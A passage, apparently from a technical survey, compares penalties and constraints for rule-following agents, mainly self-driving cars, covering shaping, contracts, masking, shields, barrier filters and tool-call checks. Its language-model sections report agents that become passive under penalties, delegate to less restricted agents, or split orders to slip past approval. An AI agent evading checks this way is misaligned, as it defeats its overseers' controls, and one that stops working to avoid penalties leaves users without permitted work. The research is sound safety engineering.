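$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)\big) = \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

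If the potential is zero at the end of the trip, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. This amount is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change. With several agents, the shaping adds the same constant to both sides of the equilibrium condition, so the equilibria stay the same, although the agents may learn a different one.

Potential-based shaping cannot act as a deterrent because it does not change the agent's best behaviour. Suppose a designer gives a potential of −5 to every state in which a car has closed the gap, and 0 to all others. Ignoring discounting, the car loses 5 when it closes the gap and gets 5 back when it leaves that state, so closing still gains it 1, 3, 4 or 8 overall. Shaping can help a car learn about a penalty, for example through a potential that falls as the gap narrows, but the designer needs a separate penalty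 that the car does not get back to make obeying worthwhile.

### Penalties that agents accept by contract

Agents can also agree to a penalty instead of having the designer impose it. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game. If all accept, they can still choose any action, but the contract changes the rewards for those actions.

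Their simplest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with −2. Suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If only one defects, both then get −1.5. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives −1 and defecting gives −1.5. If the other player defects, cooperating gives −1.5 and defecting gives −2. Both therefore cooperate and get −1 instead of −2, so both have reason to sign.

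Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats maximizes welfare. The theorem requires that everyone can see the full state of the game and that only one agent may propose contracts. If two or more agents can propose, the result may be worse, because an agent may act before the next proposal to improve what it would get by refusing.

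The proof also shows that the whole benefit goes to those harmed at the merge. Suppose that the merging driver acts for all of them and offers the four drivers a contract, under which each pays 5 for closing the gap and receives a sum for signing. Without the contract, the drivers would gain 1, 3, 4 and 8. With it, the first three leave the gap open, so they need signing payments of 1, 3 and 4. The fourth still closes it and keeps 8 − 5 = 3, so that driver needs a signing payment of 5. The signing payments total 13, and the fourth driver's payment of 5 covers the harm from closing, so the harmed side loses 13 instead of 20. This saving of 7 equals the rise in welfare from −4 to 3, and the four drivers are no better off than before.

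In one of the paper's simulations, an ambulance approaches a merge behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 reward for every step until it gets past, and each car loses 1. Under the contract, when the ambulance crosses, it transfers reward to each car behind it in proportion to the distance between them, and cars still ahead transfer reward to the ambulance. With two, four and eight vehicles, agents trained with contracts did much better than agents trained to pursue their own rewards, and about as well as a single controller steering every vehicle. However, the researchers designed the form of the contract by hand, and the software enforced it by changing the rewards directly, so no agent could refuse a transfer.

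Contracts redistribute reward, while a training penalty removes it, and this difference affects what a designer can achieve. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues analysed a dilemma in which two players each choose a level of cooperation from 0 to 1. By redistributing the players' losses in fixed proportions, a designer could steer both above one half or both below it, but never one above and the other below. When the total loss did not have to stay the same, the designer could reach every pair of levels.

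### When a fine becomes a price

People do not always respond to a penalty by violating a rule less, although in all these calculations a penalty can only make a violation less attractive. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, and they dropped it twelve weeks later. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week.

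| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that the parents' contract did not mention lateness, so before the fine they could worry that the centre would do something serious if they came late too often. Parents took the fine to mean that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after it was removed. The amount was also close to an ordinary price for the service, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine might have kept everyone on time.

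The effect may not be general. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described the day-care situation to people in an online survey. Fines reduced how often respondents expected to be late, and their answers returned to the starting level when the fine ended. The answers also showed no sign of the change in moral attitude that people often read into the original result. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the field study covered only ten centres in one part of one city. A designer who plans to fine the owners of self-driving cars should therefore measure violations before and after introducing the fine, with a comparison group.

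A trained program has no unspoken worry that a fine could replace, because its objective contains everything that affects its choices. It can still break the rule when the gain exceeds the penalty, as the fourth car at the merge does whenever the penalty is 5. A penalty equal to the harm is meant to allow such violations. If the designer meant to ban the action, a steady rate of violations despite the penalty is a sign that the penalty is too small.

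### Crash penalties that were far too small

Researchers who trained self-driving cars in simulators in the late 2010s often made this mistake with collisions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten reward functions published from 2017 to 2020. In seven of the nine that allowed the comparison, a car that crashed halfway to its destination got more total reward than one that stayed parked, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. In a reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used in 2019 for driving through a roundabout, a car travelling at the speed that earned the most reward gained about as much in a fifth of a second as it lost in a collision.

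Even when the parked car scores higher, the penalty may be too small. Knox and colleagues test this by asking how likely a successful trip has to be before driving is exactly as good as staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, that probability $p$ satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

They applied the test to a reward that Isele and colleagues had published in 2018 for crossing intersections where the view is blocked. The car gets 1 for reaching the other side, loses 10 in a collision, and loses 0.01 every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of 20 metres that takes four seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds. A successful crossing then earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a crash halfway earns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, and staying put until time runs out earns −1. So

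$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835.$$

That is about five successful crossings for every crash, or one crash every 110 metres. A car trained on this reward earns more by driving than by staying put as long as it crashes less often than that. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 9 million, with everything else unchanged. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate of how drunk 16- and 17-year-olds drive in the United States.

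Small penalties make training easier. A car that is still learning crashes often, and if each crash carries a penalty of millions, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They also suggest expressing every consequence of driving in money, so that designers do not have to invent their own weights for crashes, delay and fuel. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. A penalty set this way reflects the harm done, using a figure that somebody has had to justify. By contrast, all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

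Thirteen of the 19 studies in their wider survey also rewarded or penalized driving habits, such as staying in the centre of the lane. None of the eight studies they examined in detail separated these extra rewards from the real goal or discussed whether they were safe. Unlike potential-based shaping, such rewards can change which behaviour is best. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

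### Agents that learn to do nothing

Too large a penalty can make an agent stop doing its job. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies this in language-model agents that use tools to carry out tasks, for example by typing commands into a computer. In a common training method, the model attempts a task several times, and training reinforces whatever the better-than-average attempts did. If only the outcome counts and every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. A penalty for each forbidden action breaks the tie, because some failed attempts break fewer rules. However, the penalty can also favor attempts that do nothing, since that is the easiest way to break no rules.

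Li and Shi trained a model to prove theorems. When it lost points for faulty steps and earned none for finished proofs, its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. Adding a credit for progress prevented this in only one of three runs.

They give four rules for avoiding this. Designers should penalize specific actions that a program can check, never a mere lack of progress. They should keep rewarding the outcome. They should pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. They should make sure that the agent tries that action during training and cannot earn the credit by a trick.

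Li and Shi tested the approach on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents solve by running real commands, some of which can delete files or whole databases. They trained a small model five times with each kind of reward.

| Average per attempt | Outcome reward only | With a penalty for harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |

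The difference in success rate is within the variation between runs. The model did more useful work with the penalty than without it, so it had not avoided violations by becoming passive. But it rarely finished a task either way, so this test cannot show whether the penalty would lower a more capable agent's success rate. On simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks that the models could solve, success stayed high while violations fell to almost nothing.

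The TerminalBench figures also suggest that a penalty could easily have discouraged the agent from trying. Suppose success earns 1 and each violation subtracts $\lambda$. An agent that succeeds 12.2% of the time and commits 3.71 violations per attempt would do better to stop trying once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.122/3.71, or about 0.03, unless it first learned to commit fewer violations. Li and Shi avoid such a direct trade-off by scaling the outcome reward and the penalties separately before combining them.

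A credit can reinforce the compliant action only if the agent sometimes takes it. In one task, the model had to request access before writing to a protected file, or the write would silently fail. The model never made the request, and every method based on rewards alone ended with no successes. After training that included one demonstration, it succeeded every time on new examples.

Penalties also failed when the rules had little to do with the job. In a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as "confirm before calling" soon led the model to stop making the risky calls at all. Rules drawn from the airline's own policies avoided this, but the model did no better with them on average than with the outcome reward alone. The model still had difficulty working out which permitted change the customer wanted, because no rule could specify that.

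A language model is a poor substitute for an exact test. In a customer-service task, Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a copy of the model acting as judge. The judge caught every violation but wrongly flagged about 6% of actions. With the fixed rule, the model averaged 0.38 violations per attempt and completed a third of its tasks, although results varied widely between runs. With the judge, it averaged 0.94 violations and completed none.

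## Writing the rule as an action constraint

An action constraint needs the same yes-or-no test as a penalty, but the program has to run the test before the agent acts. When an action fails the test, the program can remove it from the agent's options, replace it with a permitted action or adjust it slightly. The program can also test whole plans and discard those that break the rule at any point.

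### Removing forbidden actions from the menu

Many learned policies give every action a score and then turn the scores into probabilities. Masking sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero. If $l_a$ is the score of action $a$, and $m_a$ is 1 when the rule permits the action and 0 when it does not, then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a\, e^{l_a}}{\sum_b m_b\, e^{l_b}}.$$

Suppose training has taught a car on the main road to favour closing the gap.

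| Action | Score | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Hold speed | 2 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Accelerate into the gap | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |

Holding speed remains about 2.7 times as likely as the other permitted action. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) apply the mask by replacing a forbidden action's score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. They prove that the usual training update remains correct for the masked policy. The update does not change the forbidden action's score.

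Without a mask, an agent that learns to avoid an action where it is useless can also learn to avoid it where it is useful. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, including going down a staircase. Going down does nothing where there are no stairs, so training lowers the action's score there. Because the network uses the same weights everywhere, the score also falls at staircases the agent has not yet reached. The probability of descending at a staircase began at 1/43, or 0.023, and fell below 0.0001. With a mask, it stayed at about 0.5 or higher.

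However, an agent trained with a mask comes to depend on it. In Craftax, one type of agent averaged 45.6 points with its mask and −0.9 without it, because it had never needed to learn when an action was available. Huang and Ontañón found a smaller drop in a simple strategy game, from 40 points to between 17 and 34 depending on map size. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained the Craftax network to predict which actions the mask would permit, and agents that used these predictions instead of the mask averaged 43.2. Predictions can be wrong, though, so a designer who masks unsafe manoeuvres in a simulator should make sure that the car also runs the actual safety check.

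### Shields that look ahead

An action can be harmless now and still make a later crash unavoidable. Suppose a car is approaching a parked lorry. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves forward by its new speed. At speed 3 with two free squares ahead, it has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. If it brakes to speed 2, it uses up both free squares, and because its next move must be at least one square, it hits the lorry.

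A shield is a program that blocks or replaces such actions. To build one, the designer starts with the set $W_0$ of all states without a collision and repeatedly removes those with no safe way forward:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_k \,\}.$$

The first round removes the state "speed 2, no free squares", and the second removes "speed 3, two free squares". When a round removes nothing, the shield permits exactly the actions that keep the car within the remaining states. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that any policy is then safe during and after learning. This holds only if the model of what can happen next is right.

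*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to several agents. In one example, a blue robot on square 3 and an orange robot on square 4 share a row of six squares. If blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, the shield makes both stay to prevent a collision. It also subtracts a small penalty from orange's reward, so that orange learns to stop proposing the move.

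Their shield intervenes only when the joint action is unsafe, and changes as few agents' actions as possible. Minimizing the number of changes can have odd results. If blue proposes to move right and orange to move left, making both stay would change two actions. Sending blue left while orange follows would change only one, so the rule favours making one robot retreat over making both wait.

A single shield for all agents soon becomes too large to compute, because the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps, so they also used several smaller shields, each covering one region. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow the move, and otherwise it stays where it is. In two tasks with four agents, this prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without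 shields there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. Because of the border checks, agents took slightly longer to reach their targets under regional shields than under a single shield on all four maps where the researchers tried both.

Another way to save computation is to analyze only the decisions the agent will face soon. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes a shield that begins analyzing the next decision as soon as the agent leaves the previous one. It computes the lowest probability of a violation after each possible action, accounting for how other agents may move in the meantime.

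### When separate shields are too cautious

Cars from different manufacturers may have no common shield. Each car could instead have its own, which permits only actions that are safe whatever the other cars do. Suppose two cars drive on either side of a free space in the middle lane. Either car can safely move in alone, but they crash if both do. Each car's shield must therefore forbid the move, and the space stays empty.

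*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this problem by having agents make promises. If the car on the left promises never to move in, the car on the right can safely move in. Before the agents start, a program checks that the promises together guarantee safety and that every agent can always keep its own. Each agent then needs only its own mask and no central controller. Traffic rules such as keeping to the right work in much the same way.

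In one of their test environments, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. The runner's shield can let it through only if the other two promise to stay on their plates until it arrives, since their leaving could cut off its way back. In three of the six environments, no set of separate shields could guarantee the safety rule without such promises.

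Several sets of promises may be safe, and some allow better teamwork than others. Adalat and colleagues let the agents train for a while under each set and favour the sets that earn the team more reward. The agents can try them all safely because the program has already checked every set. The method suits agents that share one objective, because between rival drivers, the car that promises to stay out of the free space is worse off.

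### Making the smallest change with a barrier filter

Masks and shields of this kind work on a list of actions, but a car's speed varies continuously. With a barrier filter, the policy can output any speed, and the filter changes it only as much as the rule requires.

The designer first writes the rule as a function $h$ that is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the limit. For a minimum gap of 40 metres, $h = d - 40$, where $d$ is the current gap. The filter then requires

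$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a constant chosen by the designer. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 per second, the gap may shrink by at most $0.5\,(d - 40)$ metres per second.

| Gap | Fastest permitted shrinkage | Top speed behind a car doing 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 10 m/s | 30 m/s |
| 50 m | 5 m/s | 25 m/s |
| 42 m | 1 m/s | 21 m/s |
| 40 m | 0 | 20 m/s |
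| 38 m | must grow by at least 1 m/s | 19 m/s |

Suppose the policy proposes 24 m/s. At 50 metres the filter leaves this unchanged, and at 42 metres it lowers it to 21. In general, it picks the permitted control $u$ closest to the proposed one:

$$\min_u\ (u - u_{\text{proposed}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(s).$$

This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers can solve quickly. The approach is named after the control barrier function $h$, as in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

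The car never crosses the limit, because its approach slows as the margin shrinks. If it starts at 50 metres and always approaches as fast as the filter allows, its margin over 40 metres is $10e^{-0.5t}$ after $t$ seconds. The margin is 3.7 metres after two seconds and 1.4 metres after four.

A real car cannot change speed instantly, and this limits the choice of $\alpha$. If a car closes on a constant-speed car at the highest permitted rate, $\alpha h$, it must brake at $\alpha^2 h$. At a gap of 50 metres, this is 2.5 m/s² with $\alpha$ = 0.5, which is ordinary braking. With $\alpha$ = 2 it is 40 m/s², far more than a car's brakes can deliver. If the car in front brakes too, the car behind may need to brake harder than it can. A designer can allow for this by replacing the fixed 40 metres with the safe distance from RSS, which depends on both speeds and on how hard each car brakes.

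A filter must therefore leave the car a permitted action at the next moment too, a property called recursive feasibility. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses barrier functions with this property for groups of learning cars.

### Searching only permitted trajectories

A planner can apply the rule to a whole trajectory, the car's positions and speeds over the next few seconds. It generates candidate trajectories, rejects those that break the rule at any point and picks the best of the rest. Suppose the car in front is 50 metres ahead at a steady 20 m/s, the minimum gap is again 40 metres, and the planner looks four seconds ahead. For simplicity, assume the planner's car can change speed instantly.

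| Planned speed | Gap after 2 s | Gap after 4 s | Distance covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s throughout | 50 m | 50 m | 80 m | Permitted |
| 22 m/s throughout | 46 m | 42 m | 88 m | Permitted |
| 24 m/s, then 20 m/s | 42 m | 42 m | 88 m | Permitted |
| 24 m/s throughout | 42 m | 34 m | 96 m | Rejected |

If the planner rewards progress first and smoothness second, it chooses a steady 22 m/s. The car drives the first part of this plan, then the planner repeats the search with new measurements. The last two plans begin with the same action, so whether that action is acceptable depends on what the car does next.

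A plan can also obey the rule for four seconds but leave the car about to crash in the fifth. The planner should therefore accept only plans that end with room to brake to a stop, as the backup plans in "Rules of the Road" do.

### How a ban changes the equilibrium

All four mechanisms change what agents can do, and other agents respond to the change. In the two small games from Oesterle and colleagues described earlier, banning action *c* raises joint welfare from 2 to 4 in the first game and lowers it from 8 to 4 in the second. The table gives the payoffs of the second game, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

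| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| *b* | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 6 |
| *c* | 0, 0 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both play *c*, each gets 4 and would get less by switching alone. Oesterle and colleagues treat this as the game's only equilibrium and conclude that no ban can improve the game. But with these payoffs, "both play *a*" is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. The welfare of this equilibrium is only 2. Banning *a* would remove it and leave the better one, so a ban can improve the game. This agrees with a general result that Oesterle and colleagues cite from earlier work, that a designer can raise the welfare of the worst equilibrium only by banning at least one action that agents use in it.

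### Closing a road to speed up traffic

In Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, closing a road makes everyone's journey quicker. In the version Oesterle and colleagues use, the travel time falls from 17 to 15. All drivers go from Start to End, through a junction called North, one called South, or both. The road travel times below reproduce those totals, where $x$ is the share of drivers using a road.

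| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Start to North | $2 + 6x$ |
| South to End | $2 + 6x$ |
| Start to South | 10 |
| North to End | 10 |
| Link from North to South | 1 |

With every road open, all drivers go from Start to North, take the link to South and continue to End. This takes 8 + 1 + 8 = 17. Nobody switches, because a driver who avoids the link uses one crowded road and one road that takes 10, for a total of 8 + 10 = 18.

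If the authority closes the link, half the drivers go through North and half through South. Each crowded road carries half the traffic and takes 5, so every journey takes 5 + 10 = 15. When the link is open, each driver who uses it saves time but slows everyone on the two crowded roads.

Closing the link brings the average time close to its minimum. If a share $y$ of drivers takes the link and the rest divide equally between the other two routes, the average time is $15 - y + 3y^2$. This is 15 when the link is closed and lowest, at about 14.9, when one driver in six uses it. An authority that can only open or close the link for everybody cannot achieve that split.

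### Restrictions that follow demand

The best closure can change with the traffic. Oesterle and colleagues combine two such networks, so that some drivers go from Start to End, others go from A to B, and the two groups share some roads. The table gives the travel time when one group makes up most of the traffic.

| Roads closed | Mostly Start to End | Mostly A to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 25 |
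| Link | 15 | 26 |
| Start to South | 17 | 25 |
| Both | 18 | 24 |

If demand shifts from the first group to the second and the link remains the only closed road, journeys take 26, which is longer than with every road open. An authority that wants to keep the benefit has to watch the traffic and adjust its closures.

A program can learn which actions to permit. In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues add a learner called the governance. At each step it observes the system and gives every agent a set of permitted actions. The agents choose from these sets, and the governance receives a reward that depends on how well the whole system did. It then adjusts its restrictions while the agents adjust their behaviour. This works only if the governance can enforce its restrictions.

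They tested this on agents seated in a circle, who see only their immediate neighbours and try to all play the same card. In the largest version, with 20 agents and 10 cards, the agents never all matched when they had no governance or when a central learner dictated every move. With learned restrictions, they all matched in more than 15–20% of steps in four out of ten runs. The governance left about half of the actions allowed, although it received no reward for doing so.

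The comparison somewhat favours the mixed system. Its agents received a reward whenever they matched their neighbours, while the system under full control received one only when all 20 agents matched. The agents' goal was also nearly the same as the governance's. A harder test would use drivers who all want the quickest route.

Finding the best restrictions is hard even when demand stays constant. With 20 roads there are about a million sets of closures, and the authority has to work out how drivers would respond to each. Oesterle and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee travel times less than $n/2$ times the best possible in a network with $n$ junctions. With 20 junctions, travel times could in the worst case be up to ten times longer than necessary. But when travel times rise linearly with traffic, as in the example above, closures can never shorten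 the average journey by more than a quarter.

Agents that keep learning make this harder, because their behaviour may change before the governance has learned to respond to it. Oesterle does not expect any efficient solution to the general problem and develops separate methods for special cases. Finding the right restrictions is mainly a problem when they are meant to improve welfare, because for safety rules such as a minimum gap, the designer usually knows what to forbid.

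### Checks before a tool call

A language-model agent acts on the world by calling tools, for example to send an email or place an order. A program can intercept each call before the tool runs, test it against the rules, and allow it, block it or pass it to a person. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) builds a framework around such checks. Rules that an agent must never break should be checked before the action or, if the action takes time, during it, because a check afterwards can only prevent later violations.

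The check also has to be somewhere the agent cannot avoid it. A tool that refuses forbidden requests will do so whatever the model writes, whereas an instruction in the prompt depends on the model complying. In a system with several agents, an agent that may not place large orders could also ask a second agent, without that restriction, to place them. Besanson closes this loophole by making the second agent inherit the first one's rules and by limiting each action to what every agent in the chain is authorized to do.

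Besanson tested the framework in a simulation where an agent handles 1,000 purchase orders and earns more reward the more it spends. Orders above €50,000 need approval, first-time suppliers need a review, and purchasing should slow down once 24-hour spending reaches €475,000. The table gives average violations over 50 runs.

| Where the checks are | Large orders without approval | New suppliers without review | Times over the spending limit |
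|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 |
| Filter on the model's text | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 |
| Fixed workflow rule for large orders | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 |
| General policy engine | 0 | 0 | 937.1 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 |

These results largely follow from how the simulation was set up. Three of the systems block all large orders because each has an exact test for them. SARC does better on the spending limit because it is the only one programmed to slow purchasing down, and Besanson notes that a policy engine with the same response should do about as well. The checks also create work for people. SARC passed about 160 cases per 1,000 orders to a person, which takes 16 hours at six minutes each.

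The more informative experiment used unreliable checks. In some runs the test missed a share of the violations, and in others the check sometimes failed to take effect. The last column shows the number of violations without any check, 26.8, multiplied by the probability that a violation gets through.

| Violations the test misses | Checks that fail to take effect | Large orders without approval | Simple prediction |
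|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 5% | 1.20 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0% | 2.52 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.66 | 3.9 |

The close match with the prediction suggests that the remaining violations depend both on errors in the checks and on how often the agent has a chance to break the rule. With ten times as many large orders, the same faulty checks would let about ten times as many through. Besanson concludes instead that the violations depend on the errors and not on the number of chances.

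Even an exact check enforces only what it measures. If the agent could split a €60,000 order into two of €30,000, both would pass the approval rule.

A car's constraints depend on its sensors in the same way. Suppose the barrier filter has a minimum gap of 40 metres and the sensor reads five metres too long. At a true gap of 42 metres the sensor reads 47, so the filter lets the gap shrink at 3.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s. The car can keep closing until the reading approaches 40, when the true gap is about 35. The designer can raise the minimum to 45 metres to cover errors of this size, but the car then keeps a longer gap than necessary whenever the sensor is accurate. A larger margin does not help if the sensor misses the car in front, because the filter then has no gap measurement and allows any speed.

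## Checking whether a large penalty can replace a constraint

A constraint has no weight to tune, but a program has to check every action before the agent takes it. An agent trained with a penalty needs no such check, so a designer may hope that a large enough penalty will produce the same behaviour. This works only if every policy that is best under the penalty obeys the rule and earns as much as the best policy that obeys the rule. The condition can hold for a single agent whose actions have predictable results, but it is harder to meet when results depend on chance or on other agents.

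### A finite penalty can be enough for one agent

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty can be enough. An agent that has not yet failed is either in a safe state, from which it can avoid failure forever, or in a doomed state, from which it will fail whatever it does, like the car at speed 3 with only two free squares ahead. The agent loses $p$ when it fails. There is a finite threshold $p^*$ such that, for every penalty above it, all the best policies avoid failure when they start in a safe state, and they are also the best of all the safe policies. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, because an agent that never fails never incurs it.

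The theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that rewards are bounded, and that a doomed agent can put off failure for only a limited time. The time limit matters because an agent that discounts the future also discounts the penalty. Suppose an agent can either stay safe and earn 0, or earn 1 per step for $T$ steps and then fail. With discount factor $\gamma$, the second option is worth

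$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t - \gamma^T p = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T p,$$

which is below 0 only if

$$p > \frac{\gamma^{-T} - 1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The table gives this threshold for $\gamma$ = 0.9.

| Steps before failure | Reward collected first | Weight of the penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.349 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 0.00515 | 1,930 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.0000266 | 376,000 |

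The total discounted reward hardly grows after 50 steps, but discounting keeps shrinking the penalty, so the threshold grows exponentially. The general formula of Massiani and colleagues gives 19.7 instead of 18.7 for the ten-step case, because it allows for one more unit of reward at the moment of failure.

If the penalty instead applies as soon as the agent enters a doomed state, one step after the unsafe action, it only has to be about 11 in the 50-step case. But the designer then has to know which states are doomed, and anyone who can compute that could also build a shield.

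The threshold also depends on the agent's other rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must not fall to the planet or drift out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for resting at the right distance, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned 1 per step for being near that distance at any speed, it could collect rewards on its way to failure, and the penalty had to be at least 111. A different reward function, which subtracted reward for moving fast and firing the thruster, raised this minimum to 136, because the satellite could then lose more reward by staying safe than by failing.

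Two limits of the theorem matter for learned driving. In many smooth models of motion, an agent just outside the safe region can take arbitrarily long to fail, like a ball released almost exactly at the top of a hill. $T$ then has no upper bound, so the formula gives no finite threshold. The proof also treats the values of safe and doomed states as independent, but a neural network computes both with the same weights. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still suffices for such a network.

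### Small risks defeat any fixed penalty

The theorem also breaks down when an action breaks the rule only some of the time. Suppose an overtaking manoeuvre is worth $G$ to a car and causes a crash with probability $e$. With a crash penalty of $\lambda$, the manoeuvre is worth $G - e\lambda$ on average, so the penalty deters it only if

$$\lambda > \frac{G}{e}.$$

If $G$ is 1, a crash risk of one in a thousand needs a penalty above 1,000, and a risk of one in a million needs a penalty above a million. Whatever penalty the designer picks, the car will still take an action of this value if its crash risk is small enough.

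With a fixed list of actions, one of them has the smallest risk above zero, and a penalty large enough for that action covers the others of the same value. A car's speed and distance vary continuously, so there is no smallest risk. Suppose a car gains $x$ by following $x$ metres closer than the rule allows, and this causes a crash with probability $x^2/1000$. It then maximizes

$$x - \frac{\lambda x^2}{1000},$$

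and the best choice is $x = 500/\lambda$. With a penalty of 1,000 the car follows half a metre too close, and with a penalty of a million, half a millimetre. The penalty brings the car as near to the rule as the designer likes but never quite to it. Half a millimetre hardly matters on a road, but a penalty of a million may make the car very hard to train.

Penalizing the short gap instead of the crash helps. Following too closely breaks a distance rule every time, so $e$ is 1, and in this example any penalty above 1 per metre stops the car from doing it. The designer has to trust that the distance rule prevents crashes, as with RSS.

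Sometimes every action carries some risk, for instance because any car can have a burst tyre. A constraint that forbids all risk would then rule out every action. Massiani and colleagues suggest limiting the risk in such cases, and they expect that only penalizing failure would make the agent perform worse. A cost budget is one such limit.

### For one agent, the right multiplier reaches the best value

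With a cost budget, the designer wants the policy with the highest reward $J(\pi)$ among those whose average cost $C(\pi)$ is at most $B$. Call the reward of that policy $P^*$. A multiplier method instead puts a price $\lambda$ on every unit of cost above the budget and pays the agent the same price for every unit below it. The best value at that price is

$$d(\lambda) = \max_\pi \big[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - B)\big].$$

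The value $d(\lambda)$ is never less than $P^*$, because the penalty term never lowers the objective for a policy that keeps within the budget, and may raise it. Let $D^*$ be the lowest value of $d(\lambda)$ over all $\lambda \ge 0$. The duality gap is $D^* - P^*$, and strong duality holds when this gap is zero.

The fourth car at the merge gains 8 by closing the gap. If it may do so in at most half of its merges on average, its best policy is to close the gap half the time, so $P^*$ is 4. The priced problem gives 5 at a price of 6, 4 at a price of 8, and 5 again at a price of 10. The lowest of these values equals $P^*$, so the duality gap is zero.

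Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for any single agent if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the budget (Slater's condition). Their proof describes each policy by the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, with early steps counting for more. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and if two sets of shares are achievable, some policy achieves any weighted average of them. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, so for each budget there is a penalty weight at which the best policy within that budget is also optimal for the penalised reward.

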